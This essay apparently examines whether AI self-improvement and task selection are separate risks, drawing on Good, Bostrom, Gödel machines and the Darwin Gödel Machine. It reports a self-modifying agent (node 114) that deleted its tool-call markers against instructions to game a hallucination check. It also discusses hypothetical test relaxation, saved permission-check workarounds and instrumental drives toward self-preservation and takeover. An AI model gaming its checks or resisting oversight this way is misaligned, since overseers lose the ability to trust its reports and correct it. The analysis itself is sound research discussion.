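# Choosing Tasks and Improving Code: Two Different Problems in AI Risk

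## The question and the parts of an agent it turns on

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own capability, or its successor's, and each gain makes the next gains easier to find. Task selection is deciding what a system works on next, and the decision can be made by a person, another program, or the system itself. Getting better at a job and deciding which job to do are different abilities in people, and they may be different in machines, though writing about the dangers of AI often combines them by describing a machine that grows more capable and pursues its own goals.

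Suppose a company gives a coding model (a language model that writes and runs programs) a program that trains another model by adjusting its weights using data. One run takes ten hours. The company asks the coding model to make the program run faster without making the trained model less accurate. An automatic test times each run and measures the trained model's accuracy.

In one version of the story, the coding model makes slow progress and then rewrites its own tools, including the scripts it uses to test edits and its profiler, which shows where the running time goes. It then returns to the training code with these better tools and cuts the run to five hours. In another version, the model leaves the run at ten hours and starts writing a data-cleaning library that nobody requested. We will call the first the tool-rewriting model and the second the project-switching model.

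Neither of them is the ordinary case, in which the model simply speeds up the code and stops. The ordinary case involves improvement but no self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, makes the point with an optimizing compiler, a program that turns source code into faster machine code: it may make a great many improvements, and he counts none of them as self-improvements. He divides any process of improvement into an improver and a "content base", the material on which the improver works. In the ordinary case the training code is the content base, and the model with its tools is the improver. The tool-rewriting model changes the improver. (If the training code happens to train the coding model's own successor, the line blurs, because then even the ordinary case improves a later improver.)

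### Four parts of an agent

To say what differs between the two models it helps to take an agent apart.

Capability is how well a system does the tasks it attempts. The objective is the function or standard the system uses to rank outcomes, here a shorter run at equal accuracy. Task selection is the choice of which bounded piece of work to do next. The evaluator is the test or judge used to decide whether a change to a system counts as an improvement. For the training code, the evaluator is the timer and the accuracy check. These can also serve as the evaluator for the tools, if the company or the model judges new tools by how fast the training code runs after they are used.

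*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the text of a lecture that the British statistician I. J. Good gave at IBM, already contains most of this division. Good considered an organization that has an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it. He defined learning as modifying the procedure, based on experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method for modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, "of type II", and a system that gets better at modifying its procedures does learning of type II, and so on for higher types. Rewriting a profiler because the old one wasted time is plain learning in this sense. Self-improvement starts to become recursive when the system gets better at rewriting profilers, which is learning of type II.

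Good takes the aim as given at every level. He has to, because "improve" has no meaning until something fixes what counts as better. We therefore cannot use his definition to classify a change of aim as learning or as a failure to learn. The project-switching model may be getting worse at its job or may have acquired a different one, and the notion of improvement does not determine which.

Good also saw that a machine can improve itself without outside help only if it can recognize its own improvements. When the data are points in n-dimensional space and fall into clusters, a formula can measure how well a classification separates the clusters, and the machine can reinforce whatever procedure raised the score. For more general material he had no such formula and fell back on a preference for simple hypotheses. The training code is an easy case for self-improvement because its running time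 can also be measured, whereas a model told to write "better" philosophy would have no comparable measure.

| Part | In the assignment | Tool-rewriting model | Project-switching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Skill at finding faster code | Rises | Need not change |
| Objective | Shorter run, equal accuracy | Need not change | Unclear from behaviour |
| Task selection | Company sets the assignment, model sets the steps | Same assignment, with a new step | Model replaces the assignment |
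| Evaluator | Timer and accuracy check | Still measures the work | No longer measures the work |

Two entries in the table need explanation. One is task selection in the tool-rewriting model. Nobody told that model to rewrite its profiler, so it did select a task, in the weak sense of deciding what to do next. But it did not change the assignment that the rewrite served. Almost any program that plans selects tasks in this sense, so a worry about machines that "choose their own tasks" should be about something stronger.

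The other part is the evaluator, which is easy to confuse with the objective because people build it to stand in for what they want. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), describes a case where the two differed. Designers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for in-game points. The system steered the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely, so it improved by the evaluator's measure but did not win. A coding model could similarly improve its score by editing the timer to stop early. This would be a third kind of failure, distinct from rewriting tools and from switching projects, because the assignment stays the same and the score goes up, but the training code is no faster.

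### Final and instrumental goals

The unclear entry under "objective" needs one more distinction, between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. A rough test is whether the agent would keep pursuing the goal if it stopped being useful for anything else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of tax returns: people in modern societies reliably file them, though hardly anyone has a drive to do so. They file because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they care about.

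An agent with a fixed final goal will still change its instrumental goals often. Bostrom calls this routine, since the agent learns better ways to achieve its final goal as it gets new information. The project-switching model's behavior therefore has at least three possible explanations. Its final goal may be something like low computing costs for the company, and it may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that clean data will save more than a faster script. In that case, only the means have changed. Or it may have been pursuing fast code for its own sake and now be pursuing something else for its own sake, which would be much stranger. It may also have no final goal and have simply lost track of its instructions in a long working session.

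We may not be able to tell these apart from behaviour alone. Bales and colleagues report an experiment in which a system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and learned to pick up shields because they protected it. When there were no monsters, it kept collecting shields and wasted effort on them. One can describe this as a means that had become an end or as a habit that training never had occasion to correct, and both descriptions fit the observed movements. It seems safest to speak of a system's objective where some function visibly ranks its outputs, and to keep "final goal" for cases where there is reason to think the system pursues something across changing circumstances.

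Two claims about goals carry much of the argument over AI risk, and both take their standard form from Bostrom.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and his main reason for the thesis is that an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. For example, a superintelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. He allows that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently desired to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, not how likely real systems are to have particular goals, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that installing a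 chosen goal would be easy in practice. The thesis also does not cover wisdom. Even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational agent, a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some means are useful across such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. The thesis does not cover every goal; the goal of doing nothing, for example, gains little from money. Bales and colleagues also point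 out that the thesis could be right about some entries on the list and wrong about others. Cognitive enhancement, the entry that matters most here, is among those that critics have singled out.

The two theses are compatible because one is about the variety of final goals and the other is about convergence in the means of achieving them. Someone who accepted both would expect to learn little about a machine's final goals from the fact that it is intelligent, but would still expect it to seek computing power.

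Both theses also assume, without showing, that advanced AI systems will have goals in the relevant sense. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's argument that people can and should build highly capable systems without goals. They also discuss the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's complaint that safety depends on the goals future systems actually acquire, which human intentions and training materials will constrain. A thesis about all possible goals might then be true but have little bearing on the few that engineers end up producing. These objections seem to limit what the theses can prove by themselves, but the theses are still useful as a warning against the lazy inference that a very intelligent system will therefore be benevolent.

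### Where the worry came from

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces interest in self-improving machines to the inception of computer science. The argument that such machines might escape their makers' control owes most to Good, who outlined it in a 1959 lecture. He argued that once people had built a good enough machine, for perhaps 100 million dollars, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought that this might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between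 about 1972 and 1989.

The better-known version came a few years later. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that people usually date to 1965, opens by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. The argument runs in three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
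2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, as the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* does, but Gizmodo includes it.

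The third step moves from "could" to "would". The first two premises establish that the machine is able to design a better one, but not that anything sets it to that work. In Good's 1959 version, people put the machine to work, though he did not remark on this. The later argument also requires either people to do this or a machine that takes up the task unprompted. In the vocabulary above, Good argued from capability and left task selection unstated. Much of the later dispute can be read as an attempt to supply the missing premise about task selection.

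Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the self-improving machine its usual name, "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper contrasts human culture, where knowledge has accumulated at an accelerating rate while the brain stayed roughly constant, with a seed AI, whose improvements feed back into the intelligence that makes them. But he was more cautious than the LessWrong definition, expecting programmers to do nearly all of the improving in the early stages and warning against relying on the feedback loop to produce intelligence from an unintelligent start.

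A year earlier, Yudkowsky (2001) had written separately about goals in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which distinguishes creating a mind from ensuring that it will benefit the world. He connects the two with a design rule that a machine's makers must not use any safeguard that depends on its being limited, because it may improve far past the human level. He also discusses a sceptic's scenario in which an AI, asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous open problem about prime numbers), turns the Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The AI keeps working on its assigned problem throughout, so the disaster is not caused by its switching to another project.

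Bostrom combined these ideas. *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2006; first published in 2003) says that it would be up to the designers of a superintelligence to specify its original motivations, and that these should be friendly to humans because the machine might become unstoppable. His 2012 paper set out the two theses and the combination that has dominated discussion since, an extremely capable agent with a goal as arbitrary as maximizing the number of paperclips. He thought such simple goals would be easier to build in than human-like ones.

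### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether self-improvement and choosing one's own tasks are separate problems could be asking any of three things.

They might be asking whether the two differ in kind. Based on the table, they seem to, since the tool-rewriting model can change its capability without changing its assignment, while the project-switching model changes its assignment but not its capability. However, the first model also chose to rewrite its tools. How deep the difference goes therefore depends on what "choosing a task" means, and in particular on whether it has to include choosing the final goal.

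They might instead be asking whether one causes the other. Two things can differ in kind and still cause each other, as exercise and appetite do. Capability could lead to goals, if systems acquire goals of their own as they become more capable. Goals could also lead to capability. The best-known argument for this is instrumental convergence, which holds that a machine with almost any final goal has some reason to make itself better at reaching it. Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit anyone to the other.

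Or they might be asking what is necessary for an AI to be dangerous. Bales and colleagues treat power-seeking and rapid self-improvement as separate arguments, with rapid self-improvement offering one reason to expect machines capable enough for power-seeking to matter. They also list routes to power that need no self-improvement, such as very large numbers of cooperating copies, or people handing over control because the systems are useful. The Riemann machine example suggests that an AI could be dangerous without any change to its assigned task. If these cases hold up, a safeguard against only one of the two problems would leave some of the danger in place.

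## What changes when a system improves its own code

The tool-rewriting model improved the training program on the company's two chosen measurements, running time and accuracy. If the company had chosen memory use instead, the same edits might have counted as making the program worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where an evaluator decides what "better" means. A claim that a program has improved itself is therefore incomplete until we know who set the standard and whether the program could change it.

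### Rewriting on proof

The clearest case is a theoretical machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The machine works in four steps.

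1. The designers write down a utility function, u. In the typical version, u is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life: u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]. Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the last moment of the machine's life, and E is an average over whatever is uncertain about the surroundings. For a machine that has to settle Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), the reward could be 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and check a proof or disproof.
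2. They load a starting program with two parts, a problem solver that acts on the world and a proof searcher. The problem solver may be mediocre. They also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting program itself, the cost of each computation, whatever they know about the environment, and u.
3. The searcher works through pairs, each made of a candidate rewrite and a candidate proof. It looks for a theorem of the form u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present one).
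4. When it finds such a theorem, it hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything, the searcher included.

Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side of the inequality in step 3 already includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, a rewrite that passes has higher expected utility than waiting for another. The proof that a rewrite passes must also account for every later rewrite the new program would make. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate levels for learning to learn, or for learning to do that better, because one proof covers them all.

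When a system improves its own code, people supply the standard for improvement. Schmidhuber's later survey of the field, *2006* (2007), describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". The machine may even replace this function, but only if the replacement scores higher under the current one.

A Gödel machine's design guarantees higher expected utility, but the machine becomes more capable only when that raises expected utility. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the most rewarding policy is to repeat one simple action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, a Gödel machine might delete its proof searcher and most of its other software. This is an improvement as measured by u, although the machine can now do almost nothing else.

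Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on programs that design optimizers, notes that no implementation was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. The best-known system of that kind does not use the proofs that a full Gödel machine would require.

The most obvious obstacle for a Gödel machine is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The machine's formal system covers arithmetic, so if it is consistent, it leaves some true statements without a proof, and there may be helpful rewrites that the machine can never prove helpful. Schmidhuber accepts this and is not much troubled by it, since human engineers could not prove those rewrites useful either. But engineers usually try a change and look at the result instead of waiting for a proof, so they can benefit from improvements that a Gödel machine has to pass over.

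The practical obstacles seem worse. The axioms must describe the world in enough detail to prove theorems about future reward. That is easy if reward comes from pressing a lever, but much harder for a coding agent that runs on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests, a seemingly obvious improvement that may suit one setup but confuse the agent in another, depending on the model's training and the task. The search is also slow. The initial searcher is optimal only up to a constant factor, and Schmidhuber puts such factors at far more than 10^1000 for related search methods. A Gödel machine could in principle switch to a faster searcher, but it would have to use the slow one to find the proof that justifies the switch.

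### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang and colleagues kept the self-rewriting but tested changes by experiment instead of requiring proof. Schmidhuber had tried something similar in the 1990s, with a method that undid a program's changes to itself unless the program earned reward faster afterward. By 2025, language models could program well enough to write the changes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one coding agent: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside a small program that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Engineers call this surrounding program a harness, and the harness is what the agent rewrites. A round goes like this:

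1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The program draws at random one of the test tasks that the parent failed. In some rounds it assigns a goal that the designers wrote instead, such as submitting fewer empty answers.
3. A separate reasoning model reads the parent's log and proposes a general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to carry out the proposal.
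4. The resulting child attempts ten test tasks, and about fifty more if it clears a threshold.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

Weak agents stay in the archive because they sometimes lead to good ones. Scores dropped twice along the lineage that led to the best agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified involve repairing existing Python projects. Those in Polyglot mostly involve writing short programs from scratch in several languages.

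| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% is roughly what one should expect when the winner is both selected and scored on the same fifty tasks. The full-set figure of 30.7% is the better estimate, and it is still more than double the starting score.

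The changes were ordinary engineering. The agent gained a tool that replaces a piece of text rather than a whole file, and a procedure that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best. These changes also helped with a different model and on a different benchmark. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never attempted while evolving.

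The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and the agent could not alter the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. A random draw or a designer's goal determined which of its failures it worked on. The DGM is therefore a real example of a system that rewrote its own code and got better at its task while choosing almost nothing about the task itself.

### Where the gains came from

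It is less clear whether the DGM improved itself *recursively*. Zhang and colleagues assume it did. They reason that editing one's own harness is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself. To check this, they ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, and that version's gains tapered off quickly.

Rong He (2026) reanalyzed the public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* and found little sign that improvements compounded. Better parent agents did not make better edits, and in the main SWE-bench run the average gain per edit shrank over the generations. Of the 145 edits analyzed, 12 fixed the failure that prompted them, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. A typical edit in the SWE-bench run repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

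Selection could have produced the rise from 20% to 50% by keeping the variants that happened to work. The reanalysis includes a simulation in which the true effect of an edit averages zero and the DGM's own rules determine which variants are selected and archived. The best simulated score still had a median of 51%. Self-editing does seem to have increased the share of attempts that produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, that share was 49% when agents edited themselves and 33% when the original agent edited its descendants, and the gap widened as the runs went on.

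This is a single-author preprint. Its simulation takes its settings from the runs it tries to explain, so it shows only that selection would have been enough. The test for targeted repair would also miss an edit that helped with every failure equally. Still, on this analysis, much of the credit belongs to the evaluator, which people had built, rather than to the agent. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a study of the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement, cites a wider review that found limited evidence of lasting, compounding improvement.

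One response is to change what the search rewards. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor to the DGM called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants. This measure is closer to the quality that recursion needs, but people chose this new standard too.

### A variant that gamed its test

Zhang and colleagues also applied the DGM to a different fault. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and the tool's output as plain text, including a list of passed tests, without having used any tool.

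To detect this, the researchers had the harness write special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each variant attempted three tasks and received a score from 0 to 2, with higher scores for fewer invented calls. While the agents edited themselves, the researchers hid the checking code from them.

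Over 150 rounds, one variant, node 96, reached 1.67 without gaming the check. Its lineage had tried measures such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Another variant, node 114, reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Against explicit instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the detector had nothing to find, but the original fault remained.

The boat that collected points by circling exploited a badly chosen score from inside the game, whereas node 114 changed the harness that generated the signals its evaluator read. It could do this because the harness was also the code being improved. Any self-modifying system has this weakness if its test depends on the system's own reports. Zhang and colleagues saw such gaming less often when the checking code was hidden, but hiding it did not prevent the problem.

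The archive makes the problem worse because the DGM is more likely to choose higher-scoring agents as parents. Under that rule, node 114 was a better candidate than node 96. A trick that inflates one agent's score can therefore pass to many descendants. One documented case shows that this can happen, but it is little evidence of how often.

### Sorting the kinds of self-improvement

A system can "improve itself" by correcting a typing error in its own answer or by rewriting its own tests, but these changes differ in important ways. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of self-improvement. In local improvement, a system revises its behaviour within one episode and keeps nothing afterwards. In persistent adaptation, it carries the change into later work, as a stored skill, a new tool or updated weights. In recursive development,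 it changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future changes.

Changes that persist matter for safety even when a system doesn't use them to improve itself further. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One uses the workaround and retains nothing, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and applies it again in later jobs.

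They also split improvement into an updater, U, and an evaluator, J. In each round, U proposes candidate changes based on recent experience, J guides the selection of one, and the system adopts it. This scheme does not guarantee that the change improves the system. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) likewise lists the updater and the criterion for accepting a change as separate choices in the design of a self-improving agent.

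The DGM clearly shows persistent adaptation. It is also a partial case of recursive development, because the agent does much of the updater's work, so an edit to the agent changes how later edits are made. The DGM's evaluator did not change. The tool-rewriting model would be a similar case if it kept its new profiler and used it to write better tools.

Chen and colleagues instead distinguish mainly between "bounded" improvement, which is judged by a fixed, external evaluator, and "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, in which a system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. By these definitions the DGM is bounded, as is nearly everything in the papers they surveyed. The Gödel machine is harder to classify, because it may rewrite all of its machinery but every rewrite must satisfy u. The distinction between bounded and open-ended improvement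 seems more useful for asking whether self-improvement and task selection can occur separately, because "recursive development" covers both a system that has found a better way of writing code and a system that has changed what counts as better code.

Neither scheme requires the updater to be part of what it updates. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that recursive improvement can involve AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure working together, not just one AI rewriting itself, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Greater AI involvement does not by itself meet this condition.

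When the improvement loop is spread across people and programs, as in automation at AI companies, it is harder to say who set the standard for judging changes. A person may choose the benchmark, while one program proposes changes and another accepts them. Someone who inspected each program might find no self-modifying code.

### Four boundary cases

**More hardware.** Suppose the coding model gets twice as many processors. Sienicki and Sienicki show that adding options can never lower the best result a system could achieve, whatever its objective, if its existing options keep their value and cost. More hardware is therefore about as close as possible to a pure gain in capability, although they add that a real system may use the extra options badly and that acquiring them has costs.

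If the company buys the processors, the model has not improved itself. Schmidhuber's paper describes a machine that improves its hardware unaided. A Gödel machine with a hundred-year life might prove that it should first spend ten years building faster hardware out of the physical resources around it. Its utility function would stay the same, but it could still use up resources that other people wanted.

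A language model can rewrite its own prompt, the text that tells it what to do and how. In experiments by He, a small open model called Qwen3-4B answered 180 questions under a short set of instructions, then revised the instructions after seeing one of its failures and the correct answer. Revising instructions that contained planted errors raised the score by 5.4 points on average. Revising sound instructions lowered it by 19 points, and only 4 of 27 revisions helped.

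More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because of their form. Many revisions had reworded a line that told the model to reason briefly and to finish with its answer in a set format. In a second study, where the model could not edit this line, revising instructions that were already sound lowered scores by at most one point on average, though other details of the design had changed too. A prompt can contain both advice on how to do a task and part of the task itself. "Check your arithmetic" is advice, while "end with a line containing the answer" is part of the task. A system that edits its prompt freely may change both at once, with nothing to mark which is which.

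**A newly trained successor.** The DGM did not train new models, which Zhang and colleagues left for later because of the computing required and the added complexity. If the coding model improved the code that trains its successor, and the successor scored higher on an unchanged test, this would count as self-improvement in the sense used here, even though the old model stayed the same.

A higher test score is good evidence that the successor is more capable at the tested tasks, but weak evidence that it resembles its predecessor in other respects, including any objective it may have. A programmer can read an edit to a harness line by line, but training adjusts a vast number of weights together. Gong and colleagues cite work in which a trait passed from one model to another through data that the first had generated, although nothing on the surface of the data revealed it.

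**A change to the evaluator.** Suppose the original training run takes ten hours and the trained model reaches 90% accuracy. The coding model's first revision takes five hours and reaches the same accuracy. Its second takes four hours but reaches only 88%, so it fails the company's test because accuracy fell. If the coding model then rewrites the test to tolerate a loss of two points, the second revision passes and beats the first because it is faster, but the coding model is no better at the job it was given. We can conclude that its capability has increased only if both measurements use the same test.

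Some changes to an evaluator are repairs. If the timer had been stopping early, a corrected timer would measure the same objective more accurately, and scores might well fall. Telling a repair from a relaxation requires a standard outside the new test, such as the old test, a set of tasks held in reserve, or the judgment of the people who wanted the code. The Gödel machine uses its old utility function, u, which rules out a switch to an easier goal that merely promises large rewards but also preserves any mistake the designers made in writing u.

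Changes to the evaluator also have lasting effects. A better profiler affects how quickly the coding model finds faster code, whereas a new test affects which versions survive every later round. Gong and colleagues warn that if a system revises its evaluator using outputs the evaluator has already approved, the evaluator's blind spots may get worse with each round. After enough rounds, the system could be doing different work than it started with, even though nobody reassigned it and it never dropped a project.

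Chen and colleagues find few systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review, and they consider such systems the most consequential kind. They also rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom. They acknowledge that the ranking does not address the earlier problem of choosing what is worth evaluating.

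## What it can mean for an AI to choose a task

Suppose the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had been able to pick which of its faults to work on next. It would have chosen a task in one sense, but people would have written the list it chose from and built the tests used to judge its work.

"Choosing a task" can mean at least four kinds of choice, which differ in how much they leave to other people.

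| What the system chooses | Example | What others still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Steps towards an assigned goal | Told to speed up a training program, a coding model decides to rewrite its profiler | The assignment |
| A task from a menu | The company lists twenty faults and the model picks one | The list, and often the standard for picking |
| Tasks to learn from | The model writes programming exercises and trains on them | The rule for what makes a good exercise |
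| A final goal | The model drops fast code as its final goal and takes up another | Perhaps nothing |

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls an agent fully autonomous if it can choose its own final goal. It is disputed whether any agent could do this. Existing programs plan steps, choose from lists of options and invent exercises, so we can look at how those choices work in practice.

### Whose goal it is

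The most useful distinction for sorting these cases is between executive and motivational autonomy, which the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). An agent with executive autonomy decides how to reach a goal, as a drone does when it plots its own route to coordinates that an operator has entered. An agent with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. Castelfranchi also treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from someone, about something, in some context. The coding model, for example, may be autonomous from the company in choosing its tools but not in choosing which program to speed up.

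An agent can have its own goals and still take on other people's. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011), a set of lecture slides, lists several sources of goals. Evolution or a designer may build a goal in, or the agent may learn it or work out that it is a useful means to something else. The agent may also adopt a goal, taking it on because someone else has it and keeping it only as long as they do. Adoption requires a motive. For example, a contractor may adopt a client's goal of making code faster because the contractor wants the fee.

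This suggests a test for the coding model. If the company announces that running time no longer matters, a model with an adopted goal should stop trying to reduce it. A model that continued would have either a goal of its own or a habit, like the system that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone.

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995), the computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno defined autonomy as the generation of goals. Researchers were using "agency" and "autonomy" in many senses, and the paper set out to fix their meanings. A later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, *Autonomy*, gives the reasoning. Anything that serves a goal counts as an agent, and it may have adopted the goal from another agent, which may have adopted it from a third. The chain must start with an agent that generated the goal itself, and only agents that can generate goals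 are autonomous. They generate goals from motivations, which are standing preferences of varying strength. Greed, for example, is a motivation because it specifies no particular state of affairs to bring about, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. A robber who needs a driver is just as autonomous, even though he depends on someone else.

This definition is easier to meet than it seems, because Luck and colleagues treat an agent's motivations as a fixed, innate set. A robot vacuum cleaner might qualify if a falling battery strengthened a "hunger" that generated the goal of returning to the dock, even though its designers chose the hunger. The motivation here is roughly a final goal, and the goals it generates are instrumental. A machine can therefore set its own goals, in this sense, even if people decided everything it ultimately pursues.

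Claims about current systems often depend on this ambiguity. Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, argues that "agentic" AI marks a shift from systems that pursue goals specified from outside to systems that form, maintain and revise their own. The argument is theoretical, and its examples include AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which use a language model to break a request into subtasks and revise the list as results come in. That is a real advance in executive autonomy, but it doesn't show that the programs have revised the goal the subtasks serve.

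Researchers also disagree about whether autonomy comes in degrees. Luck and colleagues hold that in principle it doesn't, because an agent either can generate its own goals or can't. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on AI ethics, describes three scales on which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden measures it: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than from an outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. The Darwin Gödel Machine would do rather well on the third scale, though it chose almost nothing about its tasks. Boden's scales therefore seem to measure something closer to self-modification than to task selection.

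Wheeler thinks they fall short of what stories about a rebellious superintelligence require, which is an agent that can form and revise a plan for its own life. He also thinks it is arguably a more pressing concern that people hand over control of serious decisions to systems with no such plan, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. A weapon that picks its targets by rules someone else wrote is only choosing among the options it was given, but it can still kill the wrong person.

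### Changing goals in the middle of a job

Goal reasoning is the branch of AI research on programs that decide which goals to pursue while they are acting. A conventional planner receives a goal and looks for a sequence of actions that should reach it. If the world changes, the planner may look for another sequence, but it keeps the goal. A goal-reasoning agent can also add, suspend or drop goals.

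Many designs compare what the agent expected with what happened. For example, the coding model might be testing a faster version of the training program and expect the run to take six hours.

1. The run stops after two hours, and the model registers the mismatch.
2. It looks for an explanation and finds that saved copies of older models have filled the disk.
3. It forms a new goal, to free some space.
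4. It ranks this goal against the one it already had, suspends the work on speed, clears the disk and then resumes.

Nobody told the model to clean the disk, and it had no reason to plan for this at the start, but the cleaning is still a step towards faster code. If the saved copies belonged to another team, though, the model could do real damage by deleting them, even while it faithfully served its assignment and chose only the means.

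Whether an AI needs to select goals depends partly on what a goal is. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, contrasts two traditions. In one, a goal is a quantity to maximise, such as the number of paper clips. In the other, which includes most work on planning, a goal is a state of the world that the agent either has or hasn't brought about, such as having *enough* paper clips. A maximiser can go on forever without selecting a new goal, but an agent of the second sort can finish and then needs a way to select its next goal. It may have no single final goal behind the whole series.

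Dennis adds that researchers had studied how an agent might select among its goals but had no widely agreed method for adding new ones. In many systems, designers write the rules that lead from an explanation to a goal, so they know in advance roughly which goals can arise. A language model can write a new goal as an ordinary sentence, which makes adding goals far easier but leaves designers unable to list what might be added.

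### The same switch from different causes

When a model chooses from a menu of tasks, a change in its capability can change its choice even if its goal stays the same. Suppose the coding model can either repair one slow function (job A) or redesign how the program loads its data (job B), which is harder but worth more. For each job, the model multiplies its chance of success, p, by the value of succeeding, v, and it takes the job with the higher product.

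| | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | A |
| Skill improves, values unchanged | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | B |
| Value of B rises, skill unchanged | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 | B |

In the middle row, the model has become better at both jobs but values each exactly as before. In the bottom row, its skill is the same but its values have changed. Someone who saw only the choices would see a switch from A to B in both cases.

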